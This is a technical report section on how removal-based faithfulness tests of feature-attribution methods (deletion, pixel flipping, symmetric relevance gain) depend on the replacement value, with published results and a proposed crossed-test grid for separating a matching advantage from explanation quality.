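One can also search directly for the explanation with the best score instead of comparing existing methods. Zhou and Shah say that an explanation solves a metric for a given input if no other explanation of that input scores higher. They prove that occlusion solves two metrics: whether removing the top word changes the decision, and the rank correlation between the relevance scores and the falls in the model's output when each word is removed alone. Strictly, the first result needs a model with only two classes, like the one in their experiment. With three or more, removing a word that causes a smaller fall in the output for the original class may still change the decision by raising the output for another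 class.

DA is solvable too. It depends only on the order of the features, and an input with L features has a finite number of orders, so at least one of them must have the smallest area. Zhou and Shah work with a version of comprehensiveness that averages the fall in the prediction over all k from 0 to L. This equals the original score minus the average DA:

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - DA_k\right] = f(x) - \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} DA_k$$

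An explanation that maximises this version of comprehensiveness therefore also minimises the area under the full DA curve, if both tests remove features in the same way.

Trying every order is impractical. The reviews average 19 words, which can be arranged in about 10¹⁷ ways. Zhou and Shah use beam search, which builds the ranking one position at a time and keeps only the most promising partial rankings:

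1. Try each word as the most important one and compute the metric's first term.
2. Keep the best B candidates, where B is the width of the beam.
3. Extend each candidate with every remaining word, add the next term, and again keep the best B.
4. Continue until the rankings are complete, then choose the best.

In the example with the maximum, the result depends on the width B. If the search minimises DA with B = 1, it removes $x_3$ first because that gives the lowest DA₁, and it ends up with the same poor curve as occlusion. With B = 2, it also keeps a candidate that starts with $x_1$. Removing $x_2$ at the next step lowers the output to 0.1, so the search arrives at the Shapley order, which is the best one available.

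Zhou and Shah set B to 100 and searched for the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Sufficiency measures how far the prediction is from its original value when only the top words remain, so lower is better. The last column of the table gives the share of words that had to be removed before the decision changed.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Decisions changed by removing the top word (higher is better) | Words removed before the decision changed (lower is better) |
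|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 23.0% | 36.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 16.9% | 39.6% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| Plain gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 | 10.5% | 54.5% |
| Random ordering | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% | 72.3% |

The search was also slightly faster than LIME, taking 4.37 seconds per explanation compared with 4.75. With B = 1 it took 0.38 seconds and still reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717. Zhou and Shah therefore ask why anyone who accepts the metric as a measure of quality would use a method that does not optimise it.

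One answer is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it, but Zhou and Shah conclude that there was at most slight overfitting to the model. They checked whether the search exploited peculiarities of the metric, or found words whose removal has a large effect only in one particular half-deleted sentence. The search did well on most of the metrics it had not optimised, as the last two columns show. They then added random noise to the rankings, because an explanation that relies on such accidents should get much worse when the order changes slightly. The search-based explanations lost quality a little faster than the others on two metrics but remained the best on those metrics, even after many words had changed places.

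Every metric in the table deletes words from the sentence, so these checks do not rule out a matching advantage. They show that success on one summary of the deletions carries over to another. Testing whether it also carries over to a different replacement would require masking the words or substituting other words. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that deletion can produce out-of-distribution inputs, but they do not study the choice of removal method.

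They also point out that the construction works in reverse. For any explanation method, one can define a metric on which it scores best, such as the negative distance between the explanation under test and the method's own. Some evaluations are circular in a less obvious way because they measure faithfulness by *completeness*, the property of Integrated Gradients that its scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to satisfy completeness pass trivially, while the others lose points. Passing is also weak evidence that an explanation ranks the features correctly. In the example $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$, an explanation that assigned all 7 points to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$ would be complete relative to zero.

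If every method scores best on some metric, a top score is evidence of quality only when there is an independent reason to trust the metric. This is less of a problem for tests of predictions, because accuracy compares a prediction with a label that the model cannot access. DA uses only the model and the input, and an explanation method can use both in advance.

### Tuning a method on the metric

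A weaker form of optimisation is to adjust an existing method's settings until its score improves. Ganz and colleagues tuned SmoothGrad on ReVeal and chose a noise standard deviation of 0.15 and 50 noisy copies per input. Even on ReVeal, the tuned method did no better than plain gradients and worse than random scores. Adjusting these two settings can produce only a limited range of rankings, while a beam search can in principle reach any ranking.

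Settings can matter more in other cases. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) introduced an attribution method that divides an image into a grid, and they tested different grid sizes on 1,000 ImageNet images. Deletion improved as the explanation became sharper, while insertion improved as the grid size decreased. A sharp explanation concentrates on the patches that make the score fall quickly. A more diffuse one adds more of the secondary information that helps the score recover when insertion starts from an empty image. They use this difference to explain why their method did best on deletion and RISE did well on insertion. Choosing the grid size by deletion will therefore give a different explanation of the same prediction than choosing it by insertion.

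Tuning on one set of images and testing on another would prevent a method from fitting the particular test images, but the method could still fit the replacement value, which is the same in both sets.

### Is a matching advantage a bias?

The case against calling it a bias starts from what importance means. Covert and colleagues describe each removal-based explanation by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. In their shorter companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), they show that every such explanation is based on a set function, which assigns a value to each set of available features. A network has no setting for a missing feature, so the function depends on what someone chooses to replace that feature with.

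On this view, the importance of $x_2$ in the numerical example depends on the reference value, and is 4 relative to zero and 1 relative to the typical value. An analyst who wants to know what a feature adds compared with a typical case should use typical values in both the explanation and the test. Testing her explanation with zeros would penalise it for using a different reference value. The matching explanation then scores higher only because the test penalises the mismatched one, and a valid test must remove features in the same way as the explanation it tests.

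In the university lecture *Evaluating XAI*, Covert and Lee (2022) take a similar position. They suggest that no explanation method is wrong, though some do not fit the user's question, and that a metric is a formal version of such a question. But they warn that a metric favours explanations that remove features in the same way it does. For example, when insertion and deletion replace removed features with zeros, SHAP with zeros scores better than SHAP with values drawn from the data. They add that there is probably no good default value.

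That last point supports the opposite case. Researchers usually publish these scores to show that one method is better than another, and readers use them to choose a method for their own systems. If there is no good default, a ranking based on zeros may not apply to a reader interested in typical values. Picard and colleagues argue that deletion is unreliable for comparing methods because the choice of replacement favours some of them, even in a linear model. In the numerical example, changing the replacement changes which explanation scores better, although the model, the input and both explanations stay the same. Reporting either result as a general difference in faithfulness would be misleading.

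The idea that importance is relative is also hard to apply to methods such as plain gradients and LRP, which do not replace features and so have no replacement value for the test to match. To be consistent, anyone who defends matching would have to say that DA is not a proper test of these methods, which would exclude two of the six in the study by Warnecke and colleagues.

Whether a match is fair therefore depends on whether something outside the test justifies the replacement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified. Requiring an explanation to describe the model's behaviour accurately does not determine which inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable result, or how to combine the results. They propose to justify these choices by the explanation's purpose.

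Their example is consumer credit in the United States, where a regulation requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing an application. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by Shapley values, with an approved applicant's profile as the reference. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this profile should be close to the borderline for approval, because the stated reasons are supposed to tell applicants where they fell short. The official interpretation of the regulation supports them, since one of the methods it describes compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo illustration used a more favourable profile, with each predictor at its 75th percentile. For this purpose, it is reasonable for both the explanation and the test to replace removed features with values from a borderline profile, and a method that does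 so deserves the score it gains by matching the test.

Even a well-justified replacement for removed features doesn't settle how to treat interactions. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit utilisation together add 4 to the model's risk score, although neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each feature, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. If the utilisation figure was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower the score by 4.

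In this case, methods that share a reference with DA can still miss the best combination of features to remove. The four factors add 9.5 in total. Occlusion ranks credit history and utilisation first, with 4 each. It does better at k = 1, leaving 5.5 while Shapley values leave 6.5. At k = 2 occlusion still leaves 5.5, because removing the second of the pair changes nothing once the first is gone, and Shapley values leave 4. The lowest possible result with two features removed is 2.5, from removing delinquency and either credit history or utilisation, and neither method selects that combination.

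## How much do the rankings of explanation methods change with the replacement value?

In examples with two or three features, changing the replacement value can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Measuring how much this matters for trained networks requires keeping the models and explanations fixed and changing only how the test removes features. The experiments below come closest to this, but they used images and time series rather than malware or source code. Their tests, called pixel flipping, deletion or perturbation analysis, produce the same kind of curve as DA.

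### Forty versions of one test

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ran pixel flipping on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They divided each photograph into patches, removed whole patches at a time, and varied three things:

- The replacement was the average colour of the dataset, content from a random training image, a single colour drawn from the photograph itself, a simple inpainting algorithm that continues the surrounding pixels, or a diffusion model that paints in realistic content.
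- The number of patches was 25, 100, 500 or 5,000.
- The model was one of two versions of the image classifier ResNet-50, which share an architecture but differ in training.

Each of the 40 tests ranked LRP, gradient times input, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, versions of the last two that average over noisy copies of the image, and a random ordering. Removing the most relevant patches first, as descriptive accuracy does, produced 17 different rankings. Removing the least relevant first, where a slower fall in the model's output is better, produced 23.

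The disagreement extends to the top of the rankings, as three of the methods illustrate:

| Replacement | Patches removed first | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | Most relevant | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Plain gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most relevant | LRP | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| Training image | Least relevant | LRP | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients |
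| Diffusion model | Least relevant | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Plain gradients |

Integrated Gradients moves from first to last of the three methods when the diffusion model supplies the replacement. Blücher and colleagues warn that someone who wanted to promote a method could choose the test on which it does best.

The replacement value doesn't account for all 17 rankings, because the tests also differ in the number of patches and the model. To compare these three choices, the team sorted the tests by each one and measured how well the order predicted agreement with the most common ranking. With the most relevant patches removed first, the correlation was 0.57 for the number of patches, 0.57 for the replacement and 0.23 for the model. The figure for the replacement is somewhat inflated because replacements have no natural order, so the team tried every order and kept the highest correlation.

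### Removing features from both ends

The result of the random ordering predicted agreement better than any of these choices did, with a correlation of 0.79. Let R be the average score as patches are removed in random order, M the average when the most relevant patches are removed first, and L the average when the least relevant are removed first. A good explanation has M below R and L above R.

R depends heavily on the replacement. If patches are replaced with content from another photograph, the new content doesn't match the rest of the image, so the model's confidence falls quickly in any order of removal. If R is only 0.1, then removing the most relevant patches first lets even a perfect explanation beat the random ordering by at most 0.1, because M can't fall below zero. Small chance differences can then decide the ranking. Removing the least relevant patches first allows a margin of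 up to 0.9, because L can rise as far as 1.

The experiment confirmed this pattern. The curves of the different methods were further apart at high R when the most relevant patches were removed first (a correlation of 0.88), and at low R when the least relevant were removed first (−0.92). On the tests with the lowest R, the random ordering beat established methods in both directions of removal.

Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two improvements over the random ordering and call the sum the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

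$$SRG = (R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

R cancels out of the SRG. For example, a harsh replacement might give R = 0.1, M = 0.05 and L = 0.45, while a mild one gives R = 0.6, M = 0.3 and L = 0.7. The improvement from removing the most relevant patches first is 0.05 with the harsh replacement and 0.3 with the mild one, but the SRG is 0.4 with both. A random ordering has an SRG of zero on average, and the highest possible SRG is 1 whatever the replacement.

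With this measure, the 40 tests produced 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The variance of LRP's score across the tests was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for R − M and 0.0128 for L − R. Anyone who already computes DA can obtain the SRG by repeating the test with the features removed in reverse order, provided both runs continue until every feature has been removed.

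A ranking that is consistent across 40 tests can still be wrong if the tests share a flaw. The SRG corrects for how far the score falls under random removal, but not for the advantage an explanation gains when it predicts how the model reacts to a particular replacement.

### Do explanations do better under their own replacement?

The comparison of 40 tests shows that rankings differ between tests, but not whether an explanation ranks higher when its replacement matches the test's, because no explanation was computed with more than one replacement. In a second experiment in the same study, Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with four of the replacements and tested each version with the same four. They left out the diffusion model because it takes so much computation, and used one model and 25 patches. The table shows how far each version's SRG fell behind that of the matching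 version.

| Replacement used by Shapley values | Test: average colour | Test: training image | Test: colour from the photograph | Test: inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Training image | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| Colour from the photograph | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Inpainting | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

The version that used the same replacement as the test came first on three of the four tests and was within 0.002 of first place on the fourth. The inpainting version gives the clearest evidence that matching helps, because it came first on the inpainting test and last on the other three. If some replacements had simply produced better explanations, the same version would have led on every test.

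The matching version led every other version by at least 0.048 on the inpainting and training-image tests. But on the two tests that fill a patch with a single colour, the versions based on training images and on each colour were within about 0.01 of each other. Differences this small may be noise, since the published comparison has no error margins.

The advantage was smaller on the part of the measure that corresponds to DA. When the team removed patches only in order from most to least relevant, the matching version led by 0.008 on average over the twelve comparisons and by 0.015 at most. It again came first on three of the four tests and second, by 0.0007, on the other. On the SRG, which makes rankings more consistent, the lead was larger in absolute terms, at 0.040 on average and 0.072 at most, but SRG scores also cover a wider range.

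Results for other methods on the inpainting test help to put these figures in proportion:

| Method | Uses the test's replacement? | SRG (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, inpainting | Yes | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, average colour | No | 0.40 |
| LRP | Replaces nothing | 0.35 |
| PredDiff | Yes | 0.33 |
| Plain gradients | Replaces nothing | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | No | 0.23 |

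Changing the replacement lowers the score of Shapley values by 0.07, but they still score 0.05 higher than LRP. PredDiff, a form of occlusion that removes one patch at a time, uses the same replacement as the test. It still scores below Shapley values computed with a different replacement, which take account of how patches act together. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that Shapley values kept their lead even under the worst mismatch.

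The mismatched Shapley values still used the same 25 patches as the test, whereas LRP scored individual pixels and the team then averaged those scores within each patch. This shared unit of removal could explain part of the remaining lead of 0.05.

The team also ran a test with the diffusion model, which none of the explanations used. On R − M, Shapley values with training images scored 0.22, LRP 0.21 and Shapley values with average colours 0.20. These scores are on a smaller scale than the SRG, so the gaps are not directly comparable, but Shapley values with average colours had now fallen behind LRP.

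*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) contains weaker evidence of a matching advantage. It introduces RISE+, a modified version of RISE, and compares the two methods on the usual deletion test and on a modified one called Deletion+. With ResNet-50, the area for RISE+ was 14% lower than for RISE on deletion and 25% lower on Deletion+. The change is smaller than these percentages suggest, because the lead of RISE+ grew only from 0.057 to 0.064, and the stated uncertainty of each score is between 0.017 and 0.033. RISE+ came first on both tests, so the ranking did not change.

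### Do removal tests agree with one another?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues had noticed the problem some years earlier, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They borrowed their approach from psychology, where a test must give consistent results before anyone can trust what it measures. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour images in ten classes, and compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using the network. The test replaced single pixels with either the dataset's average or random colours.

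Tomsett and colleagues concluded that such details can significantly affect the scores, and that rankings of methods can be untrustworthy. One of their checks, Krippendorff's α, measures how consistently a test ranks the methods across images. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their study shows that scores depend on the replacement. It does not show whether using the same replacement in the test and the explanation method helps, because they did not vary the replacement within an explanation method.

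The same limitation applies to *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* by Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023). They scored nine attribution methods and three dummy maps, one of them random, on 2,000 images from ImageNet and 2,000 from CIFAR-10. They used black, white, random and uniform replacements for the faithfulness measures, and report that the choice significantly affected the scores.

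Different measures of faithfulness also often disagreed when the replacement stayed the same. With black pixels, no pair of these measures had a significant correlation on every model and dataset. Pixel flipping and a version that removes larger regions agreed well on CIFAR-10, with a Kendall correlation of 0.79. If there were no ties, the two tests put about nine in ten pairs of methods in the same order.

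Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, reached a more comforting conclusion about replacements. They tested 14 methods on eight datasets and replaced pixels with the average, a random value or a blur of their neighbours. On ImageNet, most of the correlations between versions of the same test were high:

| Test | Average and blur | Average and random | Blur and random |
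|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion, least relevant first | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, most relevant first | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Gevaert and colleagues conclude that different replacements generally provide redundant information. They recommend choosing one sensible replacement at the start instead of repeating the whole evaluation with many.

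This does not necessarily contradict the 17 rankings, because the two studies measured different things. For each method, Gevaert and colleagues correlated the scores from different replacements across images, then averaged the correlations over methods. A high average means that a method tends to score well on the same images with one replacement as with another. It is little help in deciding which method is best. If a new replacement lowered one method's area by 0.1 on every image and left the others unchanged, every correlation between the old and new scores would be 1, but that method could move from last place to first.

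Their deletion test also removed at most 15% of the pixels, which limits how much the replacement can affect the results. Blücher and colleagues kept removing pixels until none of the original image was left.

In Gevaert and colleagues' study, the rankings also varied between images. Most of the tests had low values of Krippendorff's α, so a method that did best on one image often did not do best on another. Averages over a few images are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method, even with a fixed replacement value.

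*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that applies 20 metrics to 17 attribution methods on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. The paper argues that individual metrics are not trustworthy enough to support a ranking, and that averaging several can make the problem worse because the average depends on which metrics are included. This argument concerns the choice of whole metrics, so it supports the general concern about disagreement but does not isolate the effect of the replacement or of a match.

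### When the replacement looks like one class

All these studies averaged over inputs of different classes. Averaging can hide the distortion that occurs when the replacement value is typical of one class.

Suppose a model uses three sensor readings between 0 and 1 to decide whether a machine is running or idle. Its score for "running" is $0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3$, and its score for "idle" is 1 minus that. The model classifies a machine with readings (1, 1, 1) as running and one with readings (0.1, 0, 0) as idle, the latter with a score of 0.95. Relative to a midpoint reading of 0.5 on each sensor, sensor 1 contributes most to both predictions, followed by sensor 2 and then sensor 3. The table gives the average of DA₁, DA₂ and DA₃ for this order and for its reverse.

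| Machine | Replacement value | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Idle | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Running | 0 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Idle | 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With 0.5 as the replacement, the order 1, 2, 3 does better on both machines. Zeros increase its advantage on the running machine, but they aren't a better choice overall because they resemble an idle machine's readings. Replacing the idle machine's reading of 0.1 with 0 raises the model's confidence that it is idle. The reverse order delays this step, so it does slightly better on that machine.

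The overall result depends on the mix of classes. With equal numbers of idle and running machines, the order 1, 2, 3 wins on the zero test, scoring 0.62 against 0.70, where lower is better. With nine idle machines for every running one, it loses, scoring 0.92 against 0.91. Occlusion with zeros would also rank sensor 1 last for the idle machine, so it would benefit too.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for such effects in four public datasets. They trained two kinds of network, ResNet and InceptionTime, and used five methods to explain up to 300 test examples per class. They replaced time points with zeros, a local average, two kinds of random noise, the original values with their sign flipped, or the original values inverted around the maximum. Their score has the same form as the SRG, L − M, but they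 stopped the test after replacing half of the series.

The ranking changed most on the Wafer dataset. Gradient SHAP, one of the methods in the table, uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. Higher scores are better, and a negative score means that removing the points the method ranked least relevant did more damage than removing those it ranked most relevant.

| Network | Replacement | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Gradient SHAP | Occlusion |
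|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Zero | −0.019 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.138 |
| ResNet | Gaussian noise | −0.060 | −0.105 | 0.006 | 0.084 | −0.164 |
| InceptionTime | Zero | 0.024 | 0.079 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.278 |
| InceptionTime | Gaussian noise | 0.016 | −0.098 | 0.119 | 0.177 | −0.204 |

For both networks, Occlusion ranked first when the test replaced features with zeros and last when it replaced them with Gaussian noise. Across all the datasets, Occlusion ranked first in all eight combinations of dataset and network with zeros. With Gaussian noise, it ranked first in four and last or second to last in the other four.

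This looks like a matching advantage if occlusion itself used zeros, a common default, but other results from the same experiment count against that reading. On Wafer, occlusion also led for both networks when the test flipped or inverted the values, and its largest lead with ResNet came when the test used the local average. It did well under most replacements and badly under one. Baer and colleagues did not vary the replacement inside the explanations, so their study shows that rankings change but cannot show that they change in favour of explanations that use the same replacement as the test.

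Differences between the classes account for much of the movement. To expose them, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average score. With two classes whose average scores are a and b, the penalty is half the difference between them. If both classes have equally many examples, the adjusted score is simply the lower of the two class scores:

$$\frac{a + b}{2} - \frac{|a - b|}{2} = \min(a, b)$$

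The published averages and adjusted scores are therefore enough to estimate the score for each class. For occlusion on Wafer with InceptionTime, the adjusted scores are 0.016 with zeros and −0.419 with Gaussian noise. The class scores are about 0.02 and 0.54 with zeros, and about −0.42 and 0.01 with noise, so one class accounts for nearly all of the result on each test. On FordA, another dataset, occlusion's respectable score of 0.205 with zeros and InceptionTime is the average of about 0.41 for one class and zero for the other.

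Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks have learned to associate certain values with certain classes, as in the example of the idle machine. Their tests of constants from −2 to 2 support this: the adjusted scores on FordA and FordB were often best at 0.5, while negative constants usually gave negative adjusted scores.

Alternatively, a network may predict one class by default when the input lacks evidence for the other. Removing features from an example of the default class would then have little effect, whatever the replacement value. This fits a result on FordB, where none of the six main replacements had much effect on one class. A better replacement value would help with learned associations but not with a default class.

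Malware detection has the same asymmetry, since zeroing random features rarely changes the classification of a harmless application. A difference in average DA between two explanations can therefore come almost entirely from the malicious samples. Adding harmless applications to the test set would then shrink that difference and bring both areas closer to 1, even though neither explanation had changed.

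## How can the matching advantage be separated from explanation quality?

A score on a removal test depends on both how well the explanation ranks the features and how closely its way of removing them resembles the test's. To separate these effects, a researcher can run a crossed test, computing the same explanation with several replacement values and scoring every version on tests that use each of those values. Blücher and colleagues ran one for Shapley values on images. The method described below for interpreting the results, including the rescaling, is this report's proposal, and nobody has yet validated it as a whole.

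### Building the grid

1. Choose one trained model, one set of inputs and one explanation method.
2. Choose at least two replacement values, and preferably four or more.
3. Compute the explanation of every input once with each replacement.
4. Score each explanation on a removal test with each replacement, keeping the units, the values of k and the model output the same.
5. Arrange the average scores in a grid, with explanations in the rows and tests in the columns, both in the same order. The pairs that share a replacement then lie on the diagonal.

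Starting with a single method is best because two methods usually differ in more than their replacement values. LIME with zeros and Integrated Gradients with average values also combine features differently, and either difference could cause a gap between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends similar caution when two methods disagree about a prediction. A researcher should check that both explain the same output and the same features, compare their references and their definitions of an absent feature, and measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. She should report a substantive disagreement only if none of this accounts for the difference.

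The two-feature model $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ gives the smallest possible grid. These are the values of DA₁, where lower is better:

| Replacement used by occlusion | Zero test | Typical-value test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Typical values | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The matching pairs score 3 and 4, an average of 3.5. The non-matching pairs score 6 and 4, an average of 5.0. The matching advantage is the difference, 1.5.

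This subtraction works because every row and every column contains exactly one matching pair. Suppose the score of explanation i on test j has the form

$$s_{ij} = \mu + q_i + t_j - m\,[i = j]$$

Here μ is a constant, $q_i$ depends on the explanation, $t_j$ depends on the test, and $[i = j]$ is 1 for a matching pair and 0 otherwise. The diagonal and off-diagonal averages contain the same amounts of $q$ and $t$, so subtracting one average from the other leaves m. An easy test or a good explanation therefore can't create a matching advantage by itself.

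The row averages are less reliable. The explanation with typical values is better by 0.5 on average, but two features allow only two orders of removal. Each explanation gives the better order on its own test and the worse order on the other. The two orders' scores differ by 1 on the zero test and by 2 on the typical-value test, so the typical-value test counts twice as much in the average.

### Putting the tests on one scale

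To give the tests equal weight, one can rescale each of them with two controls:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{random} - \text{score}}{\text{random} - \text{best}}$$

"Random" is the average score when features are removed in random order, and "best" is the lowest score any order can reach on that test. A random ordering gets 0, the best ordering gets 1, and an explanation that does worse than chance gets a negative score. In the example, random is 3.5 and best is 3 on the zero test, and they are 5 and 4 on the typical-value test.

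| Replacement used by occlusion | Zero test | Typical-value test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Typical values | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both explanations now average 0, so the apparent difference in quality has disappeared. The matching advantage is still visible, because matching pairs score 1 and non-matching pairs score −1.

The closest earlier published measure is the relevance gain of Blücher and colleagues, which subtracts the score from the random result without dividing. In the example, this gives 0.5 and −1 for the explanation with zeros, and −0.5 and 1 for the one with typical values. The averages are −0.25 and 0.25, so the misleading difference of 0.5 remains. Their symmetric measure, the SRG, gives averages of −0.5 and 0.5. Only the division corrects for the larger spread of scores on the typical-value test.

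On any single test, the rescaling leaves the ranking as it was, since it changes every score by the same subtraction and division. It can still make a score easier to interpret. Zhou and Shah published both controls for their film reviews: comprehensiveness was 0.218 for a random ordering and 0.740 for the beam search. With the signs reversed, because higher is better on that measure, the rescaled scores are:

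- LIME: 0.89
- SHAP: 0.75
- Integrated Gradients: 0.59
- Occlusion: 0.56
- Plain gradients: 0.21

LIME therefore achieved 89% of the improvement that the search achieved over a random ordering.

### Reading two published grids

The comparison of RISE and RISE+ in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* forms a two-by-two grid, if one treats the modified test as the match for the modified method. The study ran it on two image classifiers, again with lower scores better:

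| Classifier | Method | Deletion | Deletion+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | RISE | 0.411 | 0.256 |
| ResNet50 | RISE+ | 0.354 | 0.192 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.398 | 0.260 |
| VGG16 | RISE+ | 0.372 | 0.219 |

On ResNet50, the matching pairs average 0.302 and the others 0.305, which puts the matching advantage below 0.004. On VGG16 it is about 0.008. RISE+ leads RISE by much more, an average of 0.061 on ResNet50 and 0.034 on VGG16, so almost all of the improvement is unrelated to the match. The individual scores have uncertainties of 0.017 to 0.039, so the matching advantage is too small to distinguish from zero.

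With only two replacements, every test matches one of the two explanations, which is a problem when one explanation gains more from its match than the other does. With three or more replacements, a researcher can compare two explanations on neutral tests, which use a replacement that neither explanation uses.

Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with each of four replacements and tested every version with all four, so each pair of versions can be compared on two neutral tests, whose replacements neither version used. On these tests, the version that used content from training images beat every other version. Its average lead on the symmetric measure was 0.012 over the version that used colours from the photograph, 0.015 over the one that used the dataset's average colour, and 0.040 over the one that used inpainting. When patches were removed only in order from most to least relevant,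 as in DA, it won five of the six comparisons and tied the sixth.

A test can be only partly neutral, though. The dataset's average colour and a colour from the photograph both fill a patch with a single colour, so a test that uses one partly matches an explanation that uses the other. One of the training-image version's two wins over the average-colour version came on a test that partly matched the average-colour version, which makes the result for training images more convincing. Even so, the smaller leads could be due to chance.

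### Problems with the two controls

A random ordering is a poor control if removal leaves most of the features it picks unchanged. Suppose an Android application has 50 of the 5,000 features that a detector checks. Removing 40 features at random would change only 0.4 of them on average, so the score would hardly move, and almost any explanation would look excellent by comparison. The control should draw only from features whose values would change when removed.

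In images, removing pixels at random leaves a speckled picture, while removing them according to an explanation often takes out connected regions. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that isolated pixels contribute to the fall in the model's output, beyond the effect of the lost information. It therefore adds a comparison, Reference Pixel Flipping, whose reference is Grad-CAM, a method that highlights image regions. Another option is to remove pixels according to an explanation of a different image, which would keep the typical shape of the removed regions but break their link to the prediction.

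Finding the best ordering is harder, because a search can usually only approximate it. Taking the best score from the beam search of width 1 would raise LIME's rescaled score on the film reviews from 0.89 to 0.93. Even the wider search may have missed the best comprehensiveness, since it did not optimise that measure alone. This error stretches all the scores on one test equally, so it doesn't affect their order. But if the search works better with some replacements than with others, the error changes the weight of each test in the averages.

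There may also be no order that is best at every k. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) show that one order is best at every k if the best sets are nested, meaning that the best set of k + 1 features always contains the best set of k. They consider this unrealistic for many models. Nesting fails in the earlier example $f = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.1x_3$, where $x_3$ is the best single feature to remove but $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the best pair. The rescaling should therefore use the order with the smallest area rather than a separate best score for each k.

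In that example, the average of DA₁, DA₂ and DA₃ is 0.40 for the best order, 0.59 for a random order and 0.67 for occlusion. Occlusion's rescaled score is −0.41, which is worse than chance, even though occlusion uses the same replacement value as the test.

If a harmless application stays harmless whatever the test removes, random and best are nearly equal, and dividing by their difference can also turn small fluctuations into large scores. Averaging the scores over all inputs of a class before dividing is safer, as is publishing the denominator for each class. If the denominator is close to zero, the test cannot distinguish between explanations of that class.

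A grid with four replacements requires 16 curves for each input, plus the controls. Møller and colleagues reduce the computation for each curve by evaluating it at randomly chosen values of k. By their bound, about 185 points are enough to estimate the curve's area to within 0.1 with 95% probability, if the model's output is between 0 and 1. An average over many inputs needs far fewer points per input, because the random errors tend to cancel.

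### Methods without a replacement value

Plain gradients and LRP don't replace features, so they have no versions to compare and no matching pairs. They can still be added to the grid as rows, but the fairest comparison is with the non-matching scores of other methods, because gradients and LRP can't benefit from matching.

A method that uses no replacement value can still have an advantage on a particular removal test. Plain gradients, for example, have one on the noise test in a linear model. The crossed test can't measure this kind of advantage. Integrated Gradients is easier to handle because its reference input can be varied like a replacement value.

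### Crossing units and group sizes

An explanation can also match the test by scoring the same patches or by removing the same number of features at once. Occlusion matches the test's group size only at k = 1. In the example with the maximum, removing the pair that occlusion picks at k = 2 leaves 1.0, while removing a random pair leaves 0.7 on average.

Patch size can matter too, as *Making Sense of Dependence* showed with different grid sizes. To measure the effect of matching patch sizes, one could compute the explanation with, for example, 25 patches and 100 patches, then test both versions at both sizes.

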